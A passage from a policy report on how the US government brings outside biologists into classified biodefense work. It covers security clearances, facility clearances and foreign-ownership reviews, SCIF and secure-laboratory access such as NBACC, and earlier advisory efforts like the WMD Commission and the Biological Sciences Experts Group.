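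The closest evidence is on preliminary determinations, which let a person start a job while the investigation continues. From April to June 2026, these took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk positions and 24 for high-risk ones. Thirteen agencies made more than 144,000 of them in 2025, each of which saved an estimated 132 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the end of that year. The council estimates that about 80% of people being vetted start work before a final decision.

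That estimate may be too optimistic for classified research. Only about half of the agencies supplied data for a recent quarter, and the figures include many jobs that involve no classified work. For example, part of the growth in 2026 came from the Agriculture Department, which tripled its checks at the lowest tier. People can also start a job without having access to classified information.

An interim clearance would probably help a virologist with a simple history and a Secret-level task. It is less likely to help one whose foreign contacts need investigation, because the early checks would reveal those contacts but not settle whether they pose a security risk. It would not help a postdoc who is not a citizen.

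### Continuous vetting

People with clearances used to go through a new investigation every few years. DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records and send an alert when something changes. The agency estimates that this reveals problems about three years earlier for people in high-risk positions and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk ones.

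After her first clearance, a scientist in a classified biology program should not have to repeat the full process as long as she stays enrolled in monitoring. Monitoring her costs the agency less than $100 a year.

But the alerts also create work, raising about 1.13 new concerns per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, the roughly 984,000 contractor employees in the system would account for about 11,000 concerns each quarter. Some of these need a follow-up investigation, which takes up investigators' time that could otherwise go to new applicants.

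An unresolved alert can also stop a cleared scientist from moving to a new contract or a special access program. Contractors complained in September 2026 that they had no reliable timetable for resolving alerts, and DCSA is now gathering more data on the problem (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). The Department of Homeland Security does publish some figures, and its average time to decide on an alert ranged from about 15 days in one part of the department to 71 in another.

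### Moving a clearance between agencies

A program could avoid most of the delay by recruiting biologists who already hold clearances. Within the Defense Department, accepting an existing clearance takes up to two days. The council does not yet publish a figure for moves between departments.

Intelligence agencies are less predictable. According to their careers site, an existing clearance may not speed up the process at all. The intelligence director's office is developing a system to help these agencies share vetting records, but an official at the March NISPPAC (2026) meeting said it was still in early planning.

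The separate approval for compartmented intelligence can add another wait, because an agency must nominate the person and formally brief them. Contractors have asked for more authority to give the briefings themselves, and told the March meeting that the military departments had made no progress on this for over a year. The Department of the Air Force has tested a faster process that cut the time by 60% to 80%. A Defense Department official estimated the gain at about $100 million a year in billable contractor time, and promised to press the other services to adopt the process.

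Of the three remedies, transfer has the clearest record of saving time, at least inside the Defense Department, but it only helps with biologists who are already cleared. A program that needed a university specialist in a particular virus would usually have to start the clearance process from the beginning. If her university had no facility clearance, the program would have to resolve that too.

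## What must a university or biotech company do to be cleared?

A university or biotech company cannot apply for a facility clearance itself. A federal agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the organization's senior managers, record and foreign ties. If a company has foreign investors, the ownership review alone commonly takes 40 weeks or more. Some universities never start the process because their own policies keep classified research off campus.

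### The steps to a clearance

Suppose a 40-person biotech company makes detectors for airborne viruses, and the agency running the virologist's Secret study wants it to take part. The requirements are in eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. The process has five main steps:

1. The agency, or a cleared contractor that wants the company as a subcontractor, asks DCSA to process it. The company must need classified information for a genuine government requirement.
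2. The sponsor provides a contract security specification, known as DD Form 254. It describes the secrets the company will see and how to protect them, and is the usual proof that the company needs access.
3. The company names a senior management official, a facility security officer and an official in charge of guarding against insider threats. All three need clearances. DCSA may require other managers to get them too.
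4. The company fills in a questionnaire about its foreign owners, directors, contracts and income.
5. DCSA decides whether the company is eligible. It must be organized under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct.

The third step could be a serious obstacle for a company whose chief executive is a permanent resident. The company would usually have to put a citizen in charge or wait for her to naturalize. Other directors may be able to stay without clearances if DCSA agrees and the company formally excludes them from classified information.

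A company that wins a contract and passes all the classified work to a cleared laboratory still needs its own facility clearance. A lead contractor's clearance must be at least as high as its subcontractors'.

Ordinary staff can start their own clearances before the company has one if they need classified information to prepare a bid or negotiate a contract. DCSA processes them at the same time as the company, which can save months. A problem with one scientist's application does not hold up the company unless she is also one of its required officials, but she cannot see anything classified until both she and the company are approved. The company still needs a sponsor, and the rule does not cover a whole laboratory team.

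The required officials wait as long as other applicants, an average of six and a half months for a Secret clearance. DCSA can grant the company an interim clearance in the meantime, but has no obligation to.

### Why sponsors are hard to find

An agency can sponsor a company for a facility clearance as soon as the company needs classified information to compete for a contract. But companies interviewed by MITRE said that agencies rarely issue the security specification before they have chosen a winner. An uncleared company then lacks the main document that would justify clearing it. One interviewee said that companies need a clearance to bid but can't get one until they win a contract.

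MITRE gathered this evidence for the Defense Department between July and November 2025, through interviews, questionnaires and focus groups. Its December report cites the experiences of 6,734 companies, but only 105 organizations took part. Thirty-five of them were security service providers and industry councils, which represented the other 6,629 companies. Twelve of the 105 were academic institutions, and only five were companies new to defense work. MITRE sorted businesses by size, not by field, so its findings may not describe biotechnology well. It also interviewed few officials. The study is good evidence of what companies find difficult, but weaker evidence of how common each problem is.

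Some interviewees said contracting officers were too busy to sponsor companies, did not know how, or preferred to leave it to large contractors. One company said a specification went back and forth four to six times because the agency's staff did not understand the form.

A large contractor may know the process better, but smaller companies told MITRE that they accepted lower profit margins as subcontractors and that a sponsor could gain access to their intellectual property. Such access would be a particular concern for a biotech company whose main asset is an unpublished method. Of the academic institutions that answered MITRE's questionnaire, 60% wanted the government to be their main or only sponsor, though the study included only 12 institutions, so this is seven at most.

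Paperwork mistakes cause further delay. Government interviewees said more than half of first submissions had errors or missing documents. Companies did not dispute this, but complained that DCSA often pointed out one problem at a time, so each correction led to another round.

### Foreign money in a biotech company

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign party has the power to affect its decisions in a way that could expose secrets or harm a classified contract. Under eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, that power may come from shares, a contract or a say in who sits on the board. It counts even if the foreign party has never used it. DCSA must treat a new applicant under FOCI as ineligible until the applicant has taken steps to reduce the risk.

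Suppose the detector company has three foreign ties. A British fund owns 10% of the voting shares but cannot appoint a director. A Danish drug maker owns 25% and has a seat on the board. A Chinese manufacturer owns no shares, but its license payments provide a third of the company's income.

The two shareholders should be manageable. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* uses similar British and Danish stakes to show which agreement fits which kind of ownership:

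| Foreign investor's position | Usual agreement | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot appoint a director | Board resolution | The board certifies that it will exclude the investor from classified information |
| Can appoint a director but does not control the company | Security control agreement | At least one cleared, independent US citizen joins the board; no limits on access |
| Controls the company | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board; the most sensitive information may need extra approval |
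| Controls the company | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Three cleared, independent US citizens take over the owner's votes; no limits on access |

A stake smaller than the British fund's can also matter. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, an agreement may be necessary once a stake reaches 5%.

The Chinese manufacturer would probably be the hardest to deal with, although it owns no part of the company. The company might have to rewrite or end the license, find other customers, or show that it could survive without the manufacturer's money. It could also separate the team doing classified work from the rest of the business. DCSA considers any security agreements between the United States and the foreign country, which would help with the British and Danish investors but not with the Chinese manufacturer.

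If the Danish firm later bought a majority, the choice of agreement would affect what work the company could do. A special security agreement would let the Danish firm keep some say in running the business. But before the company could access Top Secret information or compartmented intelligence, the government might have to find that access was consistent with the national interest. For compartmented intelligence, the Director of National Intelligence would also have to agree. A proxy agreement would not require this finding, but the Danish firm would give up nearly all control, keeping a say only in major decisions such as a merger or the sale of most of the assets.

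According to the eCFR, all of these agreements except the board resolution require a plan to keep non-citizen employees and visitors away from information they are not allowed to see, using measures such as special badges, escorts and separate work areas. The company must separate its email and networks from those of the foreign owner. It generally cannot share premises with a foreign parent, so a subsidiary in its parent's research building would have to move.

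DCSA can clear a company that cannot or will not accept such terms, but only for a single contract and only if the agency says the company's access is essential. Normally, the investor's country must also have an industrial security agreement with the United States. This exception might suit a foreign-owned vaccine maker whose product nobody else could supply.

### How long the ownership review takes

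The questionnaire takes an average of 138 hours of work, according to MITRE, though estimates ranged from 3 to 300. DCSA then took an average of 40 weeks to give final approval, and three interviewees reported waits of about two years. These figures are rough because MITRE had only 21 sources with experience of foreign ownership reviews, 11 of them companies already under an agreement. A company with one small foreign shareholder might find the process easier.

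Venture capital makes the form harder to complete because funds may be unwilling to tell the company who their own investors are. One interviewee supplied ownership tables listing stakes as small as 1% and still received requests for more. Others said that some DCSA staff did not understand how venture funds work.

A company's ownership can also change during the review. Companies that already have clearances must report such changes through a DCSA computer system, which accepts only one package of updates at a time. Interviewees said the system could lock them out of further updates for a few days to more than a year. A biotech company that raises money every year might have new investors to report before DCSA has approved the previous ones.

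DCSA can let a company start work under temporary terms while the two sides finish an agreement. The temporary terms are often stricter than the final ones, and the company may wait from several months to more than two years for a signed agreement.

MITRE's interviewees did not consistently see foreign ownership as a main barrier to government work. An expert told MITRE that about 3% of cleared companies operate under an agreement to limit foreign influence. Foreign investment is therefore not an absolute bar, but the figure does not show how many companies gave up or never tried. Companies with these agreements said that agencies sometimes avoided them because of their foreign ties, even after DCSA had approved their safeguards.

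### Inspections after approval

A cleared company should normally expect a security review every 12 or 18 months, but it may wait much longer. GAO's audit *Industrial Security* (April 2026) found that DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities but completed only 4,634 security reviews in fiscal year 2025. At that rate, each facility would have a review about once every 2.7 years.

Long gaps between reviews allow problems to build up. DCSA officials told GAO that they found 1.5 to 2.5 times more weaknesses for every year a review was late. The agency had an interest in making this case, since it had asked for hundreds more inspectors and other field staff in 2023. By September 2025, the Pentagon office that oversees the agency had not acted on any of its funding proposals.

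GAO counted 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025. Most involved classified information that had ended up on an unclassified system, and contractors reported most of the violations themselves. Contractors' security programs also had 1,032 unresolved weaknesses that September, many of them in procedures and training. A biotech company new to secret work could easily make such mistakes, although GAO did not report figures by field. If DCSA suspends a facility clearance, the company cannot bid for new classified contracts and can continue existing ones only if the agency agrees.

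A university that had a facility clearance but kept no classified material on campus would probably deal with a separate DCSA center, which oversees about 5,000 such organizations. In June 2025 the center had 11 government employees and 47 contractors. DCSA's regional staff criticized the center in all 12 of GAO's focus groups, saying it had too few staff and responded slowly to industry. The center planned to increase its remote reviews from 100 in fiscal year 2025 to between 800 and 1,200 the next year.

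The Defense Department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to deal with the shortage of inspectors, but all four were still open in August 2026. The department plans to revise how often it requires reviews, so the backlog could shrink without any more inspections.

### Why some universities keep secret work off campus

For some universities, the main obstacle is their own policy. Stanford bars research that requires secrecy, with narrow exceptions. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology generally keeps classified research off its main campus, but does it for the Defense Department at Lincoln Laboratory, a separate center that it runs. Johns Hopkins does classified work at its Applied Physics Laboratory, which is a university affiliated research center, a laboratory that a university runs under a long-term relationship with the department.

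Secrecy conflicts with much of what a university does. A doctoral student needs to publish a thesis, and other scientists need to see results to check them. A classified project would also exclude many of the virologist's students and postdocs because of their citizenship. Federal policy also holds that fundamental research should generally remain unrestricted.

The Defense Science Board, a group of Pentagon advisers, considered how to protect defense research at universities in *Balancing Openness and Security Across the DoD Academic Research Enterprise* (2023). The board credited open research with major advances in the life sciences and other fields, and concluded that the department could protect research better without losing that openness. It recommended strengthening the department's university-affiliated research centers, linking them into networks and creating regional centers. Shared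 regional security staff would help smaller universities.

The board also wanted an official at each university or in each region to hold a clearance and receive regular briefings on foreign threats. This would be much easier than clearing a laboratory, but it would do little for the virologist's study, because the official could hear a secret warning about her field and not be allowed to explain it to her.

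The board distinguished among university research projects and pointed to scoring systems that help officials identify which ones need tighter controls. It also cited a Defense Department estimate that nearly a quarter of foreign attempts to obtain sensitive or classified information in 2014 went through academic institutions. The figure is old and includes attempts to obtain unclassified material, but it supports keeping secret work in a separate, well-guarded center.

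The argument for exceptions is that an affiliated center can have the right security but lack the right people or equipment. If only one campus laboratory has worked with a particular virus, moving the project could take longer than doing it. The university could then allow a short classified project on campus, provided no student's degree depended on it. It would still need a facility clearance, so it would have to prepare well before any emergency. For most projects, having the campus virologist work part-time at a center that is already cleared would probably be simpler.

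### Would the proposed reforms speed up entry?

MITRE's most useful proposal for newcomers is probably that agencies issue the security specification no later than the call for bids and sponsor more small companies directly. The regulation already allows sponsorship at that stage, so the change would depend more on agency practice than on new law. It would also give DCSA more applications to process and, eventually, more facilities to inspect. MITRE did not estimate how much time the proposal would save.

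Better software could reduce mistakes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency has paid two companies to develop TurboFCL, which guides applicants through the forms in plain English, and planned to test it in 2026. It should help a small biotech company new to the paperwork, but it can't make a venture fund reveal its investors or shorten the queue for a DCSA reviewer. MITRE also suggested a register of vetted venture funds, so that companies with the same investors would not have to answer the same questions.

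DCSA is replacing the computer system that locks companies out. MITRE urged DCSA to finish the new one in 2026, but according to GAO, the last part will arrive in fiscal year 2028.

Another option is to clear an expert without clearing the employer. The Defense Department's Enhanced Security Program allows classified conversations with specialists and senior leaders whose companies have no facility clearance. It could let the detector company's chief scientist hear about a threat before the company committed to the full clearance process. None of the companies MITRE interviewed had heard of the program. When they learned of it, they called it a great idea but said it had little practical value, because it is limited to Secret information and most of the relevant work is Top Secret. MITRE recommended raising the limit and letting these experts read classified calls for bids.

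Other changes could make entry harder. MITRE itself proposed that every newly cleared company have a cleared cybersecurity manager. The job pays about $119,000 to $164,000 a year full-time, although a small company could fill it part-time.

A larger change comes from Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, which extends foreign ownership reviews to many unclassified defense contracts and research awards worth more than $5 million. By the end of 2025 the department had still not explained how it would apply the threshold, and companies feared that the extra cases would overwhelm DCSA. The agency added 76 industrial security staff in fiscal year 2025, but more than half went to headquarters, partly to prepare for the wider reviews. If new cases arrive faster than DCSA can train people to handle them, a biotech company could wait well beyond 40 weeks for its first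 clearance.

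## Where can classified biology be done?

Much classified biology can be done at a desk, in a secure room or on a secure computer. Many such rooms exist, but newcomers often struggle to get into them. Laboratories that can both contain dangerous pathogens and keep their results secret are much rarer. The clearest public example is the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) at Fort Detrick, an Army base in Maryland.

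### A room, a computer or a laboratory

The virologist's detection study could need three different kinds of space. She can discuss which virus worries the agency only in a room where nobody uncleared can overhear. She needs an approved computer to compare her measurements with a detector's secret performance figures. She needs a secure laboratory only if the experiment itself, or the raw data from the instruments, would reveal a secret.

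Splitting a project into classified and unclassified parts can avoid the need for a secure laboratory. For example, a university researcher could work with her students in her own laboratory to measure how long a harmless relative of a dangerous virus survives in air, and publish the results. A cleared team could then combine those results with a detector's classified performance figures in a secure room. This approach fails when the choice of experiment reveals secret information, such as when the study tests a weakness known only from an intelligence report.

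The type of room required also depends on the level of secrecy. The virologist could discuss much of her Secret-level study in an approved room at a cleared company, but reports on a foreign weapons program would often require a SCIF. Special access programs have their own accredited rooms, called special access program facilities.

### What a SCIF requires

The rules for SCIFs come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2010. A SCIF's walls, doors and ducts must prevent people outside from overhearing conversations and make a break-in easy to detect. It also needs alarms and controlled entry, and some SCIFs need shielding to stop electronic signals from escaping. People normally leave their phones outside.

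Before a company can build such a room, it needs a government sponsor with a reason for it, and an accrediting official has to review the plans. When construction is finished, the company documents what it has built and the official decides whether to accredit the room.

The official who accredits Defense Department SCIFs works for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Companies told MITRE that accreditation took from several months to more than a year, even for fairly standard rooms. The wait seemed to depend partly on which regional office handled the case. One company submitted the same documents that another site had used, but its review took three times as long because its regional office wanted different evidence.

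The military departments accredited their own SCIFs until early 2021. They lost that role partly because companies complained about inconsistent requirements, so MITRE advised against giving it back. It recommended setting deadlines, publishing each region's performance and lending DIA experienced staff until the backlog clears. In March 2026 DIA asked companies about providing "SCIF Lifecycle Support Services," according to Intelligence Community News' *DIA posts SCIF RFI* (2026). This may mean the agency wants outside help, but a request for information does not commit it to hiring anyone.

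### What a SCIF costs

There appears to be no audited government figure for the average cost of building or renting a SCIF. The cost would vary greatly with size, shielding and location, and converting an existing office would cost less than building from scratch.

In 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) offered up to $2 million across all awards to companies that would set up SCIFs for several tenants. This was a budget limit rather than a price per room, because bidders could offer space they already had.

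Secure facilities also cost money to maintain. The General Services Administration, which approves safes for classified material, is requiring companies to replace older, black-label models by October 2028. According to MITRE, industry expects this to cost hundreds of millions of dollars in total, including the cost of replacing safes that still work and are already inside accredited rooms.

Renting avoids most of the construction cost. Some companies now lease accredited rooms with classified networks, for short or long periods, to tenants that have a facility clearance. One company told MITRE that its provider demanded a nonrefundable fee to reserve space for a bid. MITRE could not verify the account. If the practice spread, a small biotech company might have to pay several of these fees before it won any classified work.

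### Are there enough rooms?

The Defense Department says it has enough SCIF space for its current missions. MITRE did not check this claim but pointed out that if it is true, the problem must be where the rooms are and who can use them.

Two military notices also fit that explanation. In May 2026 the Air Force sought commercial coworking space with a special access program facility for a 44-person technology team, and it already had a supplier in mind because of that supplier's unusual accredited building, according to Govly's *Air Force Solicitation for SAPF Coworking Space and Enterprise IT Support Services* (2026). The Space Force had asked about renting SCIF space at its Schriever base in Colorado a few months earlier, in a notice listed as the Department of Defense's *50 CONS* (2025). The notices show that military teams can lack a suitable room where they need one, although they don't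 disprove the department's claim about total capacity. A university researcher has far less influence over who gets space.

Many small companies depend on secure rooms that belong to large contractors. Some told MITRE that they had waited months to get in, although they and their staff had the right clearances. A large contractor may have no spare desks, or may have business reasons to keep a possible competitor out. Contracts rarely require large contractors to share their space, so a small company can win a classified subcontract and have nowhere to do the work.

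Using the same room for different agencies causes more trouble. Companies described rooms that had been used for years under one military department and then needed a new review when people from another department arrived, even though every part of the government is supposed to accept a properly accredited SCIF.

Sharing a room between programs usually requires a formal agreement. MITRE's figures for how long approval takes come from very few companies:

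| Step | Time reported to MITRE | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accrediting a SCIF | Several months to over a year | Interviews |
| Approval to share a SCIF | Average of 10 weeks | Four companies |
| Approval to share a special access program facility | Average of 16.6 weeks | Seven companies |
| Slowest approval to share either kind of room | 52 weeks | Interviews and questionnaires |
| Connecting to the Secret-level network | Often two years | Interviews |

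The 52-week SCIF case probably came from another part of the study, because the waits of the four companies in the second row add up to only 40 weeks. A year's wait is therefore possible but not typical.

MITRE also described sharing agreements as uncommon, although 67% of the companies that answered its questionnaire had one for a SCIF. Sharing may be fairly common among established contractors but hard to arrange quickly for a new project.

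A special access program offered to let one company use an accredited, shielded room in the same building and was willing to put the protections in writing. DCSA rejected the agreement, reportedly because of a rule about who controlled the entrance, and the company had to build another SCIF. The company saw no security benefit in this. This account does not include DCSA's side, and DCSA may have had reasons it did not share.

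Some of the demand for secure rooms is unnecessary. MITRE's interviewees said defense officials had sometimes told them to use a SCIF for work that involved only controlled unclassified information. Ending that practice would free some space without construction.

### Computers for secret data and AI models

A computer used in an accredited room needs its own approval. For a small project, a computer that never connects to a network may be enough. The virologist could use one to analyze a few thousand detector readings.

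A researcher who has to exchange classified data with a defense agency will probably need SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret information. Companies told MITRE that getting connected often takes two years, because several offices review each request and want different evidence. Some contracts end before the connection is ready. MITRE proposed a 180-day limit and a single system for tracking requests.

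Once connected, a company can reach only the services the department has approved for its contract. These limits often block tools the work requires, and some companies had staff carry classified disks from place to place instead. Top Secret work uses another network, JWICS. A cleared visitor may be allowed into a shared SCIF but unable to log in to JWICS there.

Large AI models need more computing power than most secure rooms have. A small model with downloadable weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) could run on a stand-alone machine. The largest models need racks of specialized chips, which usually means using a classified cloud, a commercial data center that the government has approved for secret work. Amazon and Microsoft both run cloud services for Secret and Top Secret data.

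Some advanced AI models already run on classified systems. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that US national security agencies were using its Claude Gov models there. For other models, the developer would have to agree to put the weights on a system it might not control.

Contractors often need permission from the owner of the classified information before they can use a cloud system that DCSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency have already authorized. Large companies told MITRE that getting this permission can take months. Approved systems outside the cloud don't require it, so some programs stay on older machines. The delay is a particular problem for AI, since a model could be out of date by the time permission arrives.

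A model can move from the open internet to a classified system after security checks, but its answers are harder to bring back because someone must first confirm that they contain nothing secret. If a tester asks a model to find the weak point in a classified detector design, the question is secret and the answer may be too. Typing that question into an ordinary chatbot would put the secret on a company's unclassified servers.

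Software could help by attaching a classification label to each piece of data. But MITRE found that labels often disappear when files move between networks, so staff have to relabel the files by hand. A test that produces thousands of answers could require a lot of relabeling.

### When the laboratory itself is secret

Biologists grade laboratories from biosafety level 1 (BSL-1) to BSL-4 according to how well they contain pathogens. BSL-3 laboratories handle microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, and BSL-4 laboratories handle the most dangerous ones, including those with no vaccine or treatment. Doing classified work in such a laboratory changes almost every part of how it operates.

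NBACC's job advertisement *Research Associate, Virology/Toxinology* lists requirements for both secrecy and containment. Applicants had to be US citizens who could get an interim Secret clearance and later a Top Secret one. They also needed immunizations, medical monitoring, approval to work with select agents, and enrollment in a program that checks whether staff remain reliable.

**Maintenance.** A BSL-4 laboratory needs systems that supply breathing air, decontaminate liquid waste and run chemical showers. NIH pays part of the cost at university laboratories because neither the universities nor their research grants can cover all of it. In a secret laboratory, the engineers who repair these systems would also need clearances or escorts. NBACC's operator received an order worth up to $2.2 million for a year of subcontracted upkeep, upgrades and repairs, according to HigherGov (2025), a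 site that tracks federal contracts.

Sterilizing waste kills a virus but may leave the label on a tube readable, so staff would have to destroy any secret information as well as the pathogen. NBACC's yearly order for sterilized waste disposal and some site services was about $509,000 (Govly, *Battelle Secures Contract for Sterilized Lab Waste Disposal Services*, 2025). The public summary does not show how much of this cost, if any, is due to secrecy.

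A DNA sequencer stores results on its own computer. If those results were classified, that computer would need the same approval as any other computer that handles classified data. The manufacturer could not connect to it over the internet to fix a fault, and the laboratory might have to remove the drive before sending the sequencer away for repair.

Everything that leaves a BSL-4 laboratory must be decontaminated, so scientists usually send data out electronically instead of carrying out their notes. For secret results, they would need an approved connection from the containment area to a classified system outside. Cameras used to monitor staff safety might also record secrets, so their footage would need protection too.

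These demands make it hard to add secrecy to an existing laboratory. A SCIF next to the containment area would be cheaper and could be used for planning and analysis, but it would not protect an experiment whose raw data were secret as soon as the instrument produced them.

### Which sites combine containment and secrecy?

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) to study biological threats and analyze evidence from biological crimes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007), written during construction, the whole building could be accredited as a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). The government expected a final workforce of 120, more than 95% of whom would need Top Secret clearances with access to compartmented intelligence.

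DHS expected only 20% to 25% of the contractor's staff to need security clearances during initial operations, and at least 40% to 60% during the transition that followed. A new secret laboratory could take the same approach, starting with unclassified experiments while most of its scientists waited for clearances.

The estimated construction cost was $141 million, $13 million more than first requested. DHS's *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center*, a web page archived in 2020, gives the size as 160,000 square feet, about a third of it laboratories. That works out to about $880 per square foot in the prices of the time. The figure covers high containment and offices as well as security, so it is a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary SCIF.

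Running NBACC probably costs more over time than building it did. DHS planned to give the next operating contract to the current contractor, Battelle National Biodefense Institute, without competition. OrangeSlices AI's *DHS announces intent to re-award $480M National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* describes a 10-year, $480 million contract, an average of $48 million a year. The contract pays for research and analysis as well as running the building.

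By 2020 NBACC had more than 150 employees and laboratories at BSL-2, BSL-3 and BSL-4. DHS listed it as one of only seven BSL-4 accredited sites in the country. Its page mentions "sensitive experiments" but does not state how many are classified. BNBI, the institute that operates NBACC, has advertised for a security officer for classified information systems, so NBACC very likely has classified computer systems on site as well as secure laboratories.

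There is less public evidence about other sites. The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, also at Fort Detrick, is the Defense Department's best-known high-containment laboratory. It housed NBACC's forensic center while the new building was under construction, and the Congressional Research Service noted that some of the center's work there might be classified. This shows that an Army laboratory could host classified work, but it doesn't show how much the laboratory does now.

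The Energy Department's three nuclear weapons laboratories are other possible sites. *Additional Considerations* (2025), from the congressional commission on biotechnology and national security (NSCEB), credits them with strong facilities and large-scale computer modeling. But it calls their biological programs "incidental" and recommends that Congress give them more money and authority. Lawrence Livermore is probably the strongest candidate. It has a BSL-3 laboratory, houses a federal center for biodefense information and uses computer models to design medical countermeasures. None of this establishes that it runs classified experiments with live pathogens.

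Many other high-containment laboratories do mainly open research. The National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations*, which describes the system in 2011, lists federal support for BSL-4 laboratories in Galveston and Boston and for 13 regional BSL-3 laboratories. These laboratories have the containment a secret program might want, but to do classified work they would need accreditation, cleared staff and, in most cases, a university willing to accept it.

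Secret pathogen research also raises diplomatic problems. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons, and other countries may suspect a laboratory of violating it if they cannot see the laboratory's work. DHS set up an internal office to check that each NBACC project complied with the treaty before it began. Some arms control experts wanted reviewers from outside the department, because DHS also ran and paid for the research. A review by several agencies would probably be more convincing, but every reviewer would need a clearance and a secure place to read the plans.

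### Would shared and mobile rooms help?

In September 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced about 50 mobile SCIFs with their own information systems. It plans to place them at military bases, centers that help small businesses win government contracts, and other sites. It called the lack of secure space "a persistent barrier" for companies.

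The rooms should be most useful to companies that have a facility clearance but keep no classified material on their own premises. The detector company, for example, could read a secret report in a nearby room without building its own. The lawyers Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* that users would still need a company clearance and that it was unclear who would pay. Fifty units would also be few for the whole country.

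ODNI is trying a commercial version with its multi-tenant SCIFs. It called for proposals through its research agency, IARPA, in *SCIF Space OT* (2026). A trial under that call might show that at least two tenants could use a site at the same time without seeing each other's secrets. Bidders also had to explain how they would bring in new tenants, set prices and copy the model elsewhere. ODNI extended the deadline for first proposals twice, from April 17 to May 1.

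This could suit a biotech company that needs a secure room for a few months. But $2 million is a small budget for the whole program. A room accredited by one agency also has limited use if other agencies won't accept the accreditation. MITRE considered that acceptance essential for rented rooms, since a provider can't spread its costs over many tenants if each new agency demands another review.

MITRE also proposed a register of accredited rooms, showing their location, classification level and spare capacity. Officials would have to check it before approving a new building. The register would be on JWICS, so a company without access to that network would need an official to search it. As proposed, it would not list laboratory equipment or biosafety levels, so an official looking for a secure BSL-3 laboratory would need another source.

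The proposal with the widest effect would make sharing secure rooms the default and require programs to justify any new room. It could open up existing space at little cost. Officials worry that sharing would blur who is responsible for security and require more monitoring. MITRE attributed much of this worry to misunderstanding, but it spoke to few officials, and some of their concerns may be justified, since more people in a room means more chances for someone to see information they don't need. Standard agreements could set out each program's responsibilities, and programs with unusually sensitive information could keep their own rooms.

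All these measures provide desks, meeting rooms and computers. The nearest equivalent for secure containment is NBACC's "Work for Others" program, which lets other federal agencies use its laboratories. A university or company would need an agency to arrange the work, and NBACC's cleared staff would probably do most of the experiments. The virologist could help design a test and interpret the results in the building's secure rooms, while her own laboratory continued the unclassified part of the study.

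## How well have earlier efforts to bring outside biologists into classified work gone?

The government has had little trouble finding eminent biologists who will advise it in secret. It has been less successful at using more than a few of them, and it has released very little evidence of whether their advice was good. In most of the known efforts, scientists were asked to read, discuss and advise part-time. There is hardly any public evidence of university biologists doing secret experiments.

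### What the 2005 commission found

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons program. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no direct evidence that it had one after 1996. The WMD Commission (2005), led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, spent a year examining how the agencies handled nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

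The commission's chapter on biology, *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response*, describes analysts who relied heavily on assumptions and had too little contact with scientists. They neglected universities, companies, the Energy Department's laboratories and even the CIA's own technical experts. In Afghanistan they made the opposite mistake and underestimated how ambitious al-Qaeda's biological program was. The commission thought outside experts would help analysts judge what an enemy could really do, though it did not blame either error mainly on a shortage of biologists.

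Analysts studying foreign biological weapons programs could not consult Americans doing the equivalent job, because the United States had ended its own offensive program 35 years earlier. Analysts studying foreign nuclear programs, by contrast, could consult thousands of Americans who ran nuclear programs for a living.

The separation also hurt biologists inside the government. A senior official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) complained that the agency received poor intelligence and had no regular place to discuss it. These problems made it harder to decide which vaccines to work on first.

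The commission did find one promising effort, the Defense Intelligence Agency's Bio-Chem 2020. Outside scientists met to discuss new biological threats, usually at the unclassified or Secret level, and published occasional papers. They did not review specific intelligence reports. A National Security Council official praised the project but called it a "cottage program." The commission wanted steadier advice than unpaid volunteers could give, and fresher advice than the agencies could get from their own scientists, some of whom had not published research in over a decade. It proposed:

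- a paid advisory group of leading life scientists
- part-time government service for biologists and health professionals, who would review analysis and answer questions
- fellowships for postdocs to do one or two years of unclassified research
- scholarships for graduate students who agreed to work in intelligence afterwards.

A National Academies committee gave similar advice in *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006). It wanted Congress to create an independent science advisory group for the intelligence agencies. The agencies set up a group at about the same time, but kept it under their own control.

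### The Biological Sciences Experts Group

The Biological Sciences Experts Group began in about 2006. According to an internal concept paper, it was to have 12 members from outside the government, supported by a larger network of experts (described in Aftergood 2010, *Experts Advise IC on Classified Biosecurity Activities*). The National Counterproliferation Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, managed the group, and a committee of intelligence agencies steered it.

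Members were supposed to help agencies design experiments, plan how to collect information and interpret the results. The concept paper barred them from collecting intelligence or writing finished analysis. This arrangement would suit the virologist, who could join as an individual for a few days' paid work.

For years the public learned almost nothing about what the group did. The intelligence director's office responded to a Freedom of Information Act request by saying it could not disclose a single fact about the group's actions or accomplishments, according to the FAS (2010), a scientists' association that campaigns against excessive secrecy. The office did not officially name the members either.

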